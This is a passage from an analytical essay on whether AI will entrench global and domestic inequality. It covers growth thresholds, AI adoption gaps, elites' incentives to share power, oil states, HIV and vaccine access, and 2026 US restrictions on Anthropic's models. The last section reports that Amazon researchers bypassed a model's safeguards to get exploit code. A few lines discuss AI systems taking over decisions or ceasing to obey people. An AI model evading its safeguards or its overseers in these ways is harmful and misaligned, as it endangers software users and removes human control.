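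#### Trade and the 50% threshold

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. Extensive trade makes countries' growth more like that of a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow on its own, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it.

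A country with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still pull ahead. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might pass that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from a quarter to about 73%, close to Davidson's figure of 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

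This threshold concerns a country's total output, not how well its people live. A small country could be very rich and still account for almost none of the world economy. A poor country could also grow quickly if the leading bloc let it trade as a member.

#### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to work out for itself how to build the chipmaking machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML.

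Davidson thinks a determined leader might accept the losses from ending trade. He supposes that output everywhere would fall to a third of what it was. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. But if the leader relied on imports more than its rivals did, it would lose proportionally more output, and its share could fall below 50%.

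#### Copying

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. Inventing a technology is harder than copying it, which is one reason Japan and China could grow faster than the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can train on the model's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

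Businesses would also have strong reasons to spread the technology, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to make advanced robots in existing German factories. The robots would be in Germany, and if several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the gains.

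Davidson expects technology to spread to lagging countries unless there is a large, coordinated effort to stop it. The American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. He thinks it might do so if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

His German example is less encouraging for Malawi, which has few factories to offer an American AI company. Copying could therefore prevent one country from dominating the world economy but still leave the poorest countries far behind.

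#### Fear of setting a precedent

The last objection is that people might refuse to form a winning bloc because they fear becoming the next victims. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

Davidson doubts that fear of a precedent would hold countries back. Democracies in a bloc might trust one another because they shared an ideology. If a single country took the lead, its government could prevent its own regions or companies from splitting off.

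#### Companies and space

Davidson also thinks it possible, though unlikely, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then need to turn that into physical production before rivals caught up. If it owned $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world.

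Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. Even if countries claimed space in proportion to their output, they would preserve the shares they had at the time. Suppose one country had 90% of world output only because its technology was 50 years ahead, and it claimed 90% of the solar system during those years. When other countries caught up technologically, they would have only the remaining 10% to use.

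It is uncertain whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly everything in space. Its rivals would have good reason to stop it, and Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

### How AI is spreading now

AI has reached poorer countries much sooner than earlier technologies did. The World Bank estimates that poorer countries widely adopted computers and the internet about 20 years after rich ones. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half of it.

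The models are also getting easier to run. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned). By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters was about as capable, and models of that size can run on a phone.

But people in poor countries use AI much less. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap is wider for whole populations, because fewer people in poor countries are online. Comin and Mestieri found a similar gap in how intensively people used earlier technologies.

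AI raises a country's productivity much more if firms reorganise their work around it than if people only use chatbots for tasks such as writing letters, though that can save them time. The World Bank surveyed firms with at least five workers in the United States, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand.

| Firms and type of use | United States | Average of the six developing countries |
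|---|---|---|
| All firms, chatbots | 34% | 20% |
| All firms, AI agents or automated processes | 24% | 10% |
| Firms with 20 or more workers, chatbots | 51% | 27% |
| Firms with 20 or more workers, AI agents or automated processes | 42% | 14% |

Larger American firms are about twice as likely as their counterparts to use chatbots, but three times as likely to use AI agents or automate processes. The survey leaves out the smallest businesses, though nearly 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people.

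Access alone may not help a struggling business. In Kenya, small business owners could ask an AI assistant on WhatsApp about stock, customers and marketing. Only owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing and applying its advice.

The computing power behind AI is far more concentrated than its use. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI. About 900 million people in the region are still offline. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend about $775 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. A Kenyan firm can use a data centre in Virginia, so this imbalance needn't stop it from becoming more productive.

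The gap in basic access is narrowing in one sense, because new tools reach most countries almost at once. The surveys cover a single period, so they can't show whether the gap in productive use is widening. But the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies if current trends continue. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to faster adoption there.

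In the paper's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries still grow faster, but the ratio of advanced countries' output to theirs would take about 56 years to halve, compared with about 25 without AI.

### Signs that a gap was becoming permanent

A growing income ratio would not by itself show that poor countries had lost their chance to catch up. In Latham-Proença's model, a fixed ten-year delay makes the ratio rise to almost 5 and then level off.

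Measuring how many years each country is behind would be more informative. If a country's average income in 2035 equals the leader's in 2015, it is 20 years behind. If its income in 2045 equals the leader's in 2017, the lag has grown to 28 years, even though the country is richer. A lag that lengthened for decades, through booms and recessions, would be strong evidence against catch-up.

A stable lag could still become permanent if the leading country used its head start to acquire things that others could not reproduce later. Claims to resources in space would be an obvious warning sign. Foreign ownership of most new robots and factories in poorer countries would be a less dramatic one, because output there could then catch up while residents' incomes did not.

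Slower copying would also be a bad sign. Researchers could track how long firms outside the leading countries take to match the best models and robots, and how many of the best models are released openly. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, although a trend this short could easily reverse.

Call-centre jobs in the Philippines could disappear without proving Korinek and Stiglitz right, if the workers moved into other industries that paid equally well. It would be more worrying if export revenue also fell, garment orders moved back to rich countries, and no new exports replaced the lost ones.

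The lagging countries with the best chances of catching up are the most important to watch. If a country with unreliable electricity and poor schools falls behind, better policy might still help it. But if countries with reliable power, educated workers and full access to the best AI also fell further behind year after year, there would be much less reason to expect the others to catch up.

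## Whether people keep political power when their work is not needed

A country could keep pace with the leaders in AI and still leave most of its people without a say in its government. Several hopeful arguments assume this won't happen. The taxes that Albrecht suggests, and those that Alexander expects voters to demand, would require a government that still answers to people who no longer earn wages. Whether a government would do so depends partly on why governments began to answer to ordinary people.

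### Why elites extended the vote

For most of the past 5,000 years, nearly all states were dictatorships. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) reports that by 1914 about a fifth of independent states let all men vote in competitive elections, and that by the early 2000s about 60% of states were democracies.

Rich rulers gave the vote to poor people who would then tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rulers did this to prevent revolution, and that the poor would not have believed any lesser promise.

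A small example shows how their model works. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people are poor and earn $50 each, while the other 20 earn $300 each. Taxes can't exceed 40%, because above that rate people would switch to work the government can't tax. If the poor could vote, they would tax everyone at 40% and split the money equally. A revolution would destroy half the economy and give the poor whatever was left.

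| Outcome | Each poor person gets | Each rich person gets |
|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | $50 | $300 |
| Votes for everyone | $70 | $220 |
| Revolution | $62.50 | Nothing |

When the poor are able to revolt, the rich could keep power and offer them the same $70. But the rich would stop paying once the danger passed, and the poor know it. If the poor expect a chance to revolt in one year out of ten, and value each year 10% less than the one before, the offer is worth a steady $53.80 to them, so they would do better to revolt. The vote is worth a steady $70 because it lets them set the tax every year. The rich therefore grant the vote and keep $220.

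The poor are less likely to win the vote if they can revolt in most years. If they could revolt in eight years out of ten, the rich would have to keep paying them, and the offer would be worth $66.40. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy.

British history fits the model fairly well. After years of riots, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that the purpose of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More riots preceded the reform of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, though growth in the number of skilled workers also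 contributed to this fall.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations for why elites extended the vote. A growing belief in equality among elites would not easily explain why Sweden and Germany democratised so long after the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe. The idea that British politicians wanted grateful new voters fits poorly with the Conservatives' loss in the election that followed their own reform. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered more when women got the vote.

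von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, as crowds and strikers can frighten a government without owning guns. His review also covers two other reasons for sharing power. Rulers needed large armies, and many European countries widened the vote around major wars. Employers also needed educated workers, which made public schooling useful to the rich.

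Boix puts more weight on the kind of workers employers needed. Early factories used unskilled labour, wages stayed low, and elites feared what a poor majority would do with the vote. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Average pay in the American car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. A well-paid majority had less reason to demand drastic redistribution.

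These theories disagree about the past, but all of them tie political rights to something that full automation would weaken.

### What automation would change

In the example, the poor would accept no redistribution if a revolution would destroy more than 60% of the economy, because it would leave them with less than $50 each. Automated police and soldiers could make revolt look far worse than a 60% loss. The rich would then not need to offer money or votes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would also lose their force.

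But the model is better at explaining how people get the vote than how they might lose it, because it assumes that elites can't take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) drop that assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions* and find that democracy is less secure in very unequal societies, where the rich have more to gain from a coup. If full automation made incomes as unequal as Trammell and Patel expect, the rich would be more tempted to attempt a coup, and other people would be less able to resist it.

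In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to public spending. They think governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by income tax benefits when a school produces better engineers. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, the school would only cost it money. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for them.

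They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and have high poverty. They expect AI's effect to be stronger because an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and has to prepare for the day the oil runs out.

One warning sign would be a change in where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue.

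In this account, powerful people gain at everyone else's expense, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the powerful could lose control too. The paper points out that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Tax offices rely on most people paying voluntarily, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems did all this work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, even if no AI system were plotting against them.

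A minister might first ask an AI system to summarise a bill, and later rely on it to write the law and explain what it means. Voters could replace the minister, but the next one would depend on the same system. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of control in different areas can reinforce one another. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against limits on automation.

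They distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people may be well off but lose influence, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is compatible with everything Alexander predicts about living standards. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

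In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts show societies heading for disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, and the expectation of mass unemployment could likewise lead to protests, new parties or bans long before machines can do every job.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries and firms that hold back will lose out to those that don't. That may be true in the long run, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss resistance during the transition, when employers and armies still need people. A strike by hospital staff would still close a hospital even if AI could do half their work. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if the transition is slow and people act early.

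### What citizens receive in states that live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that can fund themselves without taxing most people's work. They differ greatly from one another in how they treat their citizens.

| Place | Who governs | What citizens receive |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Elected government | Public services, and a national fund worth over $300,000 per person in April 2025 |
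| Alaska | Elected government | A yearly cash dividend ($1,000 in 2025) and no state income tax |
| Oman | Sultan | Rapidly expanding public services; child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | President who has ruled since 1979 | Very little; infant deaths fell from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010 |

Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, or some $9,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, so voters could decide what to do with the money. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

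In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the state's dividend to save money, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, but cash payments may not keep people politically active. Alaskans who received a state bonus for older residents before an election were less likely to take part in politics.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make the most useful comparison, because neither had a democracy to protect its citizens. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, note that both were very poor around 1970 and that both had natural-resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. They argue that Oman's rulers paid for welfare because they faced rebels who wanted to overthrow the whole system. They then tested this explanation statistically on oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world.

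This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's emphasis on revolt, but it's a poor basis for optimism about AI. Drago and Laine point out that rulers who buy people off can return to repression later, and that AI could help them detect threats early. The amount shared also matters. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) model oil money and find that sharing a large part of it can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can set it off.

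### Whether oil weakens democracy

Four places can't show whether oil money generally harms democracy. Political scientists have disputed the question for more than two decades, and *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2015) counts hundreds of studies on it.

Ross's own study from 2001 compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that states that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and that this was true outside the Middle East as well. He found some support for three explanations:

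- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less say.
- They can afford larger security forces.
- Oil brings in money without creating the education and industrial jobs that help people organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that oil states might have been undemocratic for reasons that predate oil. They followed individual countries over time, using records that went back as far as 1800, rather than mainly comparing oil states with other states. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil or minerals, and that in many of their tests the countries became more democratic.

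Ross and Jørgen Andersen then argued that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after governments in developing countries took control of it in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Others think the apparent worldwide pattern is due to a few events particular to the Middle East and North Africa.

The disagreement leaves the intelligence curse plausible but unproven. If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the profits first. AI profits would go to private companies before governments taxed them, so a government might, unlike the Saudi state, depend on a few company owners. Even the most repressive oil states have needed human soldiers and officials, so none of these studies could measure what happens when a government does not need people.

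### How voters might keep control

Norway's example suggests that people could keep control of AI wealth if they had strong institutions before it arrived. Many rich countries already have elections, courts and a free press. They could also write new rules before they automate their armies and ministries. For example, a legislature could require police robots to obey the courts when a minister's order breaks the law.

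Nusrat Molla of Princeton's Andlinger Center says researchers agree that strong institutions protect against the resource curse, but that resource wealth can itself weaken those institutions. People have less reason to demand accountability from a government that doesn't need to tax them. Norway has avoided this problem for half a century, but most Norwegians still work and pay tax.

Elections don't guarantee generous redistribution either. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy does not uniformly reduce after-tax inequality. But full automation would remove one reason to limit redistribution, because high taxes would no longer discourage work.

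If this let voters raise the tax in the earlier example from 40% to 80%, each poor person would get $90 instead of $70. Each rich person would keep $140 instead of $220, and so would have a stronger reason to fight democracy. Redistribution would do less damage to the economy, but the rich would gain less from it because they would no longer need healthy, educated workers.

People without useful work might also keep some leverage because a large, discontented population can make any society harder and more expensive to govern.

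These replies are much stronger if voters set the rules while the economy still depends on their work, because that gives them bargaining power. If they wait until their work is no longer needed, they will have to hope that the people who control the machines keep obeying election results.

### Whether owners would keep their property

The owners of AI may be less secure than they or their critics think. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that shareholders would be as unnecessary as workers in a fully automated economy, because machines would do the work, the state would enforce the law, and shareholders would have only a legal claim to the profits.

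In a war, the government might want to take over an AI company's factories. The owners could sue, but they would have no army to resist with. Today, governments that seize businesses tend to damage the economy, because managers and engineers stop working hard if they expect to lose what they earn. Obedient AI systems would keep working just as hard, which would reduce the economic damage from confiscation as well as from redistribution.

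The essay's argument depends on its claim that the rich have little political power of their own. Trammell and Patel expect highly concentrated ownership to give owners political and military power. If they are right, the owners might control the state before it had any reason to act against them.

Confiscation would not necessarily harm ordinary people either. A government strong enough to take AI companies from their shareholders could give the profits to its generals or its citizens, depending on who controlled it.

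The same essay predicts that the rulers will also lose control. An AI system can respond to an attack before a president has woken up, so countries at war would gain an advantage by letting AI systems make more of the decisions. Eventually the humans in charge would have only a ceremonial role.

If AI systems stopped obeying people, shares would be worthless. Property rights are records that someone has to enforce, and a far more powerful AI would have no obvious reason to enforce them for humans. But if AI systems remain about as obedient as their makers intend, they will probably have instructions to follow national laws, including property law. An executive who wanted to change those instructions in secret would need help from staff and would have to avoid being stopped by shareholders or the government. Property rights could survive simply because the people supervising the transition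 own a lot of property.

Roman history suggests that a permanent underclass could stay unfree even if ownership is insecure and the owners are replaced. Rich landowners gradually made many small farmers dependent on them, and the emperor Constantine later tied tenants to the land by law. The senatorial class gained from this, but by the eighth century military and church elites had replaced it across the former Western Empire, while many peasants were still unfree.

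People can be stuck at the bottom even if those at the top keep changing. A coup, a war or a machine takeover could ruin the first owners of AI without giving anything to the people they had excluded. Some medieval peasants bought their freedom, but they had work to sell. Under full automation, a person without property would need a vote or someone's generosity to escape.

The insecurity also weakens the case for getting rich quickly as protection. Savings would help during a difficult transition, but a large fortune would offer little safety if its owner had no influence over whoever controlled the police and army. A new ruler might even see the richest people as rivals and target them first.

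### Why foreigners are in a weaker position

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share because poor people in the same country could take everything from them. Poor people abroad have never been able to make that threat. They have had influence as workers, customers, suppliers and allies, and full automation would weaken most of those roles.

Like Leicht's clerk in Manila, they have no vote over the companies that own the best AI or the government that taxes those companies. The Philippine government could tax AI services sold to local businesses, but local customers who had lost their jobs would have less to spend.

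Living in the rich country doesn't solve the problem for people who aren't citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Citizens receive subsidies, help with housing and access to well-paid government jobs. Most foreign workers receive wages and a residence permit that depends on having a job or a sponsor, and the government can deport them if they cause trouble.

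Gulf employers at least need those workers. A builder from Nepal can go home, or choose Malaysia next time, and that puts some limit on how badly employers can treat him. If robots could build the towers, he would have no such choice. Drago and Laine expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants after full automation, because these countries now admit immigrants mostly for their work.

American voters could keep firm control of their government and vote themselves a comfortable income without sending anything to Malawi, and Malawians would have no vote in American elections with which to oppose this.

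## Whether cheap goods reach the people who cannot pay

American taxpayers have helped pay for HIV treatment in Malawi for about two decades, which shows that a rich country can do a great deal for people even when it doesn't need their work or fear their anger. But the history of HIV drugs also shows that poor people may wait a long time for something that is cheap to make.

### HIV drugs after 1996

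In 1996 doctors found that a combination of three drugs could turn HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one. A year's treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000. Deaths in rich countries soon fell sharply, but most people with HIV lived in Africa, where hardly anyone could pay.

Patents accounted for most of the price. India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, and in February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. By 2023 the Global Fund, which finances treatment in poorer countries, paid less than $45 a year for a better combination.

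| Year | People on treatment | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 100,000 in sub-Saharan Africa | 2% of those who urgently needed it |
| 2005 | 810,000 in sub-Saharan Africa | 17% of those who urgently needed it |
| 2010 | 7.7 million worldwide | About a quarter of everyone with HIV |
| 2024 | 31.6 million worldwide | 77% of everyone with HIV |

Cipla's offer cut the price by about 97%, yet almost three years later only one in fifty Africans who urgently needed the drugs was taking them. Many African governments spent less than $20 per person on health each year, so even $350 was far too much for them.

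Together, campaigners, courts and donors broke the deadlock. Drug companies had sued the South African government over a law that let it import cheaper medicines, but dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world. That November, members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Donors set up the Global Fund in 2002. A year later, President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, an American programme to spend $15 billion on HIV over five years.

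The low price of HIV drugs made donor aid far more effective. If PEPFAR had spent its whole budget on drugs, it could have treated 300,000 people for five years at $10,000 per person per year, or 8.6 million at $350.

Some of the delay had little to do with money. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency USAID, argued in 2001 that many Africans would not take their pills on time because they didn't use clocks. Edward Mills and colleagues later reviewed studies of patients on the drugs and found that 77% in Africa took them reliably enough, compared with 55% in North America.

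South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back treatment. In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people the government treated with the number it could feasibly have treated, and estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

The episode supports Alexander's expectation that people will share what costs them little, but millions of people died during the seven or eight years it took.

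### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months at a time, reached poor countries much faster. Its maker, Gilead, charges $28,218 a year in the United States. The pharmacologist Andrew Hill and colleagues estimate that mass production could lower the cost to about $25.

In October 2024, before regulators had approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention, Gilead licensed six other manufacturers to sell the drug in 120 countries, without anyone having to sue. A year later, funders and two of those manufacturers agreed on a price of $40 per person per year, about one seven-hundredth of the American price.

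The FDA approved the first generic version of injectable lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug, 16 months after it approved Gilead's version (Unitaid, *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention*, 2026). The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced deliveries to Zambia and Uganda in November 2026.

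Until then, poor countries had relied on Gilead's own production. The company had originally agreed to supply enough for up to 2 million people over three years without making a profit. About 1.3 million people catch HIV each year, and a prevention programme has to protect many people for each infection it prevents, so this could not be enough. Unitaid acknowledged in *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) that demand had far outstripped supply.

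The generic injection also depends on a supply of tablets, which people starting lenacapavir take on the first two days. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that a lack of tablets could undermine the whole rollout.

Gilead's licence leaves out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although volunteers in all four took part in trials of the drug. Gilead loses almost no revenue by letting others supply Zambia, which would never have paid $28,000 a person, but it might lose real revenue in Brazil. Uninsured Americans can't buy the generic for $40 either, because its approval was only "tentative", which means that it meets American standards but patents still keep it off the American market.

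### COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines were cheap too. AstraZeneca sold its vaccine for roughly $3 to $5 a dose, so two doses for 40% of the people in low-income countries would have cost less than $3 billion. But by the end of 2021, fewer than 10% of people in those countries had received even one dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries.

Several teams have estimated how many deaths a fairer distribution of COVID-19 vaccines would have prevented. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London (2022) fitted a model of infection and death to data from 185 countries and territories, then reran it as though every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick (2022) used data from 152 countries to model a more even split of the available doses. Nicolò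 Gozzi and colleagues (2023) modelled 20 poorer countries as though they had either vaccinated at the rate of rich countries or received their actual doses earlier.

| Study | Imagined change | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Every country vaccinates 40% of its people by the end of 2021 | About 600,000 |
| Moore and colleagues | Countries share doses more evenly | 1.3 million |
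| Moore and colleagues | The same, and rich countries keep restrictions for longer | 3.8 million |
| Gozzi and colleagues | Poorer countries vaccinate as fast as rich ones | 54% to 94% of deaths, depending on the country |
| Gozzi and colleagues | Poorer countries get the same doses, but sooner | 6% to 50% of deaths, depending on the country |

The totals differ mainly because the teams modeled different changes. Even the smallest is larger than the population of many cities. But the data are weak, because many poor countries didn't count deaths reliably, and the teams assumed that clinics could have given the extra doses.

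In early 2021, factories could not make enough COVID-19 vaccine for everyone, so some people had to wait however generous governments were, but governments chose who waited. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses in advance, and they vaccinated healthy young adults before most African nurses had received a dose. India also put its own people first. It stopped large exports in the spring, when its infections surged, although poor countries had been counting on an Indian factory for much of their supply.

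The shortage explains much less of what happened later in the year. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses in 2021, and meeting the target of two doses for 40% of the world's people would have taken about 6.3 billion. But rich governments kept large reserves and donated many doses late. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because they were about to expire. Doses became plentiful during 2022, and the main obstacles then were too few staff and refrigerators, and people who no longer wanted the vaccine.

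Lack of access to the drug companies' know-how was also a barrier. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and related protections on COVID-19 products. Members didn't agree on a waiver until June 2022, and it was much narrower and by then made little difference.

### Foreign aid as donors grew richer

Foreign aid has mostly fallen as a share of rich countries' income, though it should have risen if people gave away more of their income as they became richer.

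| Year | Official aid as a share of donors' national income |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.54% |
| 1970 | 0.33% |
| 1980 | 0.35% |
| 1990 | 0.33% |
| 2000 | 0.22% |
| 2010 | 0.31% |
| 2023 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | About 0.26% |

These figures come from the OECD, which has changed some of its counting rules, so small differences mean little. Average incomes in donor countries roughly tripled over the period. Aid fell as a share of donor economies but still grew in dollars, because those economies became much larger.

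Politics explains the rises and falls in foreign aid better than donors' wealth does. Aid shrank in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and rich governments no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for allies. It grew again in the 2000s, when campaigners pressed for debt relief and HIV treatment, and governments worried that poor states would shelter terrorists. In 2024 Norway gave about 1% of its national income and the United States about 0.2%. Only four countries met the United Nations' 1970 target of 0.7% that year.

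In 2025 the American government closed USAID after cancelling most of its programmes, and total aid from rich countries fell by nearly a quarter. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, and the OECD expected the total to fall again in 2026. Donors were cutting aid even though they had not suddenly become poor. Davide Rasella and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the American cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8 million to 20 million. They extrapolated from the relationship between past aid and death rates, so the true number depends heavily on whether other governments fill the gap.

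This record is evidence against the idea that wealth makes people more generous, but the case for cheap sharing doesn't quite need that idea. Donor countries' combined income is about $65 trillion. If it grew a hundredfold and they still gave 0.26%, aid would come to $17 trillion a year, or about $3,100 for each of the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, compared with about $31 now. That would fall far short of a floor of $100,000, but it would nearly double the average income in those countries.

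The calculation fails if governments stop giving aid, and the largest donor cut its aid quickly in 2025. Much aid also never leaves the donor country, because governments count some of what they spend hosting refugees as aid.

### The 2026 limits on leading AI models

AI models differ from pills because a company can serve a customer in Lusaka from the same computers it uses for a customer in Ohio. But the American government and AI companies restricted access to the best models several times in 2026. These restrictions affected different people for different reasons, though Leicht treats them as one trend.

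Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations in early April. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security holes in important software, and the company feared that criminals would use it to break into computers. *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free credits. Nobody else, including nearly all Americans, could buy access at any price.

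Anthropic then wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic disputed the shortage, and *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (Axios, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint".

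On 2 June, about two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more partners in over 15 countries. India is the only developing country among those named in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. A bank in Zambia could still benefit indirectly, because many partners write software that organisations elsewhere use, and repairing that software makes it safer for all of them.

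President Trump signed the executive order on early government access, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the same day. The order is weaker than Leicht's summary. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". It also rules out using the scheme to require licences for new models. The order didn't end anyone's access, though it could delay a foreign customer's access if developers cooperate.

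On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government used export controls to order the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

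Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter cited national security without giving details. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. If so, the order kept foreigners away from one product but not from the dangerous ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

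American allies were not exempt. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption at the G7 summit. An unnamed American official called the idea "completely illogical", according to a New York Post story relayed in Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government.

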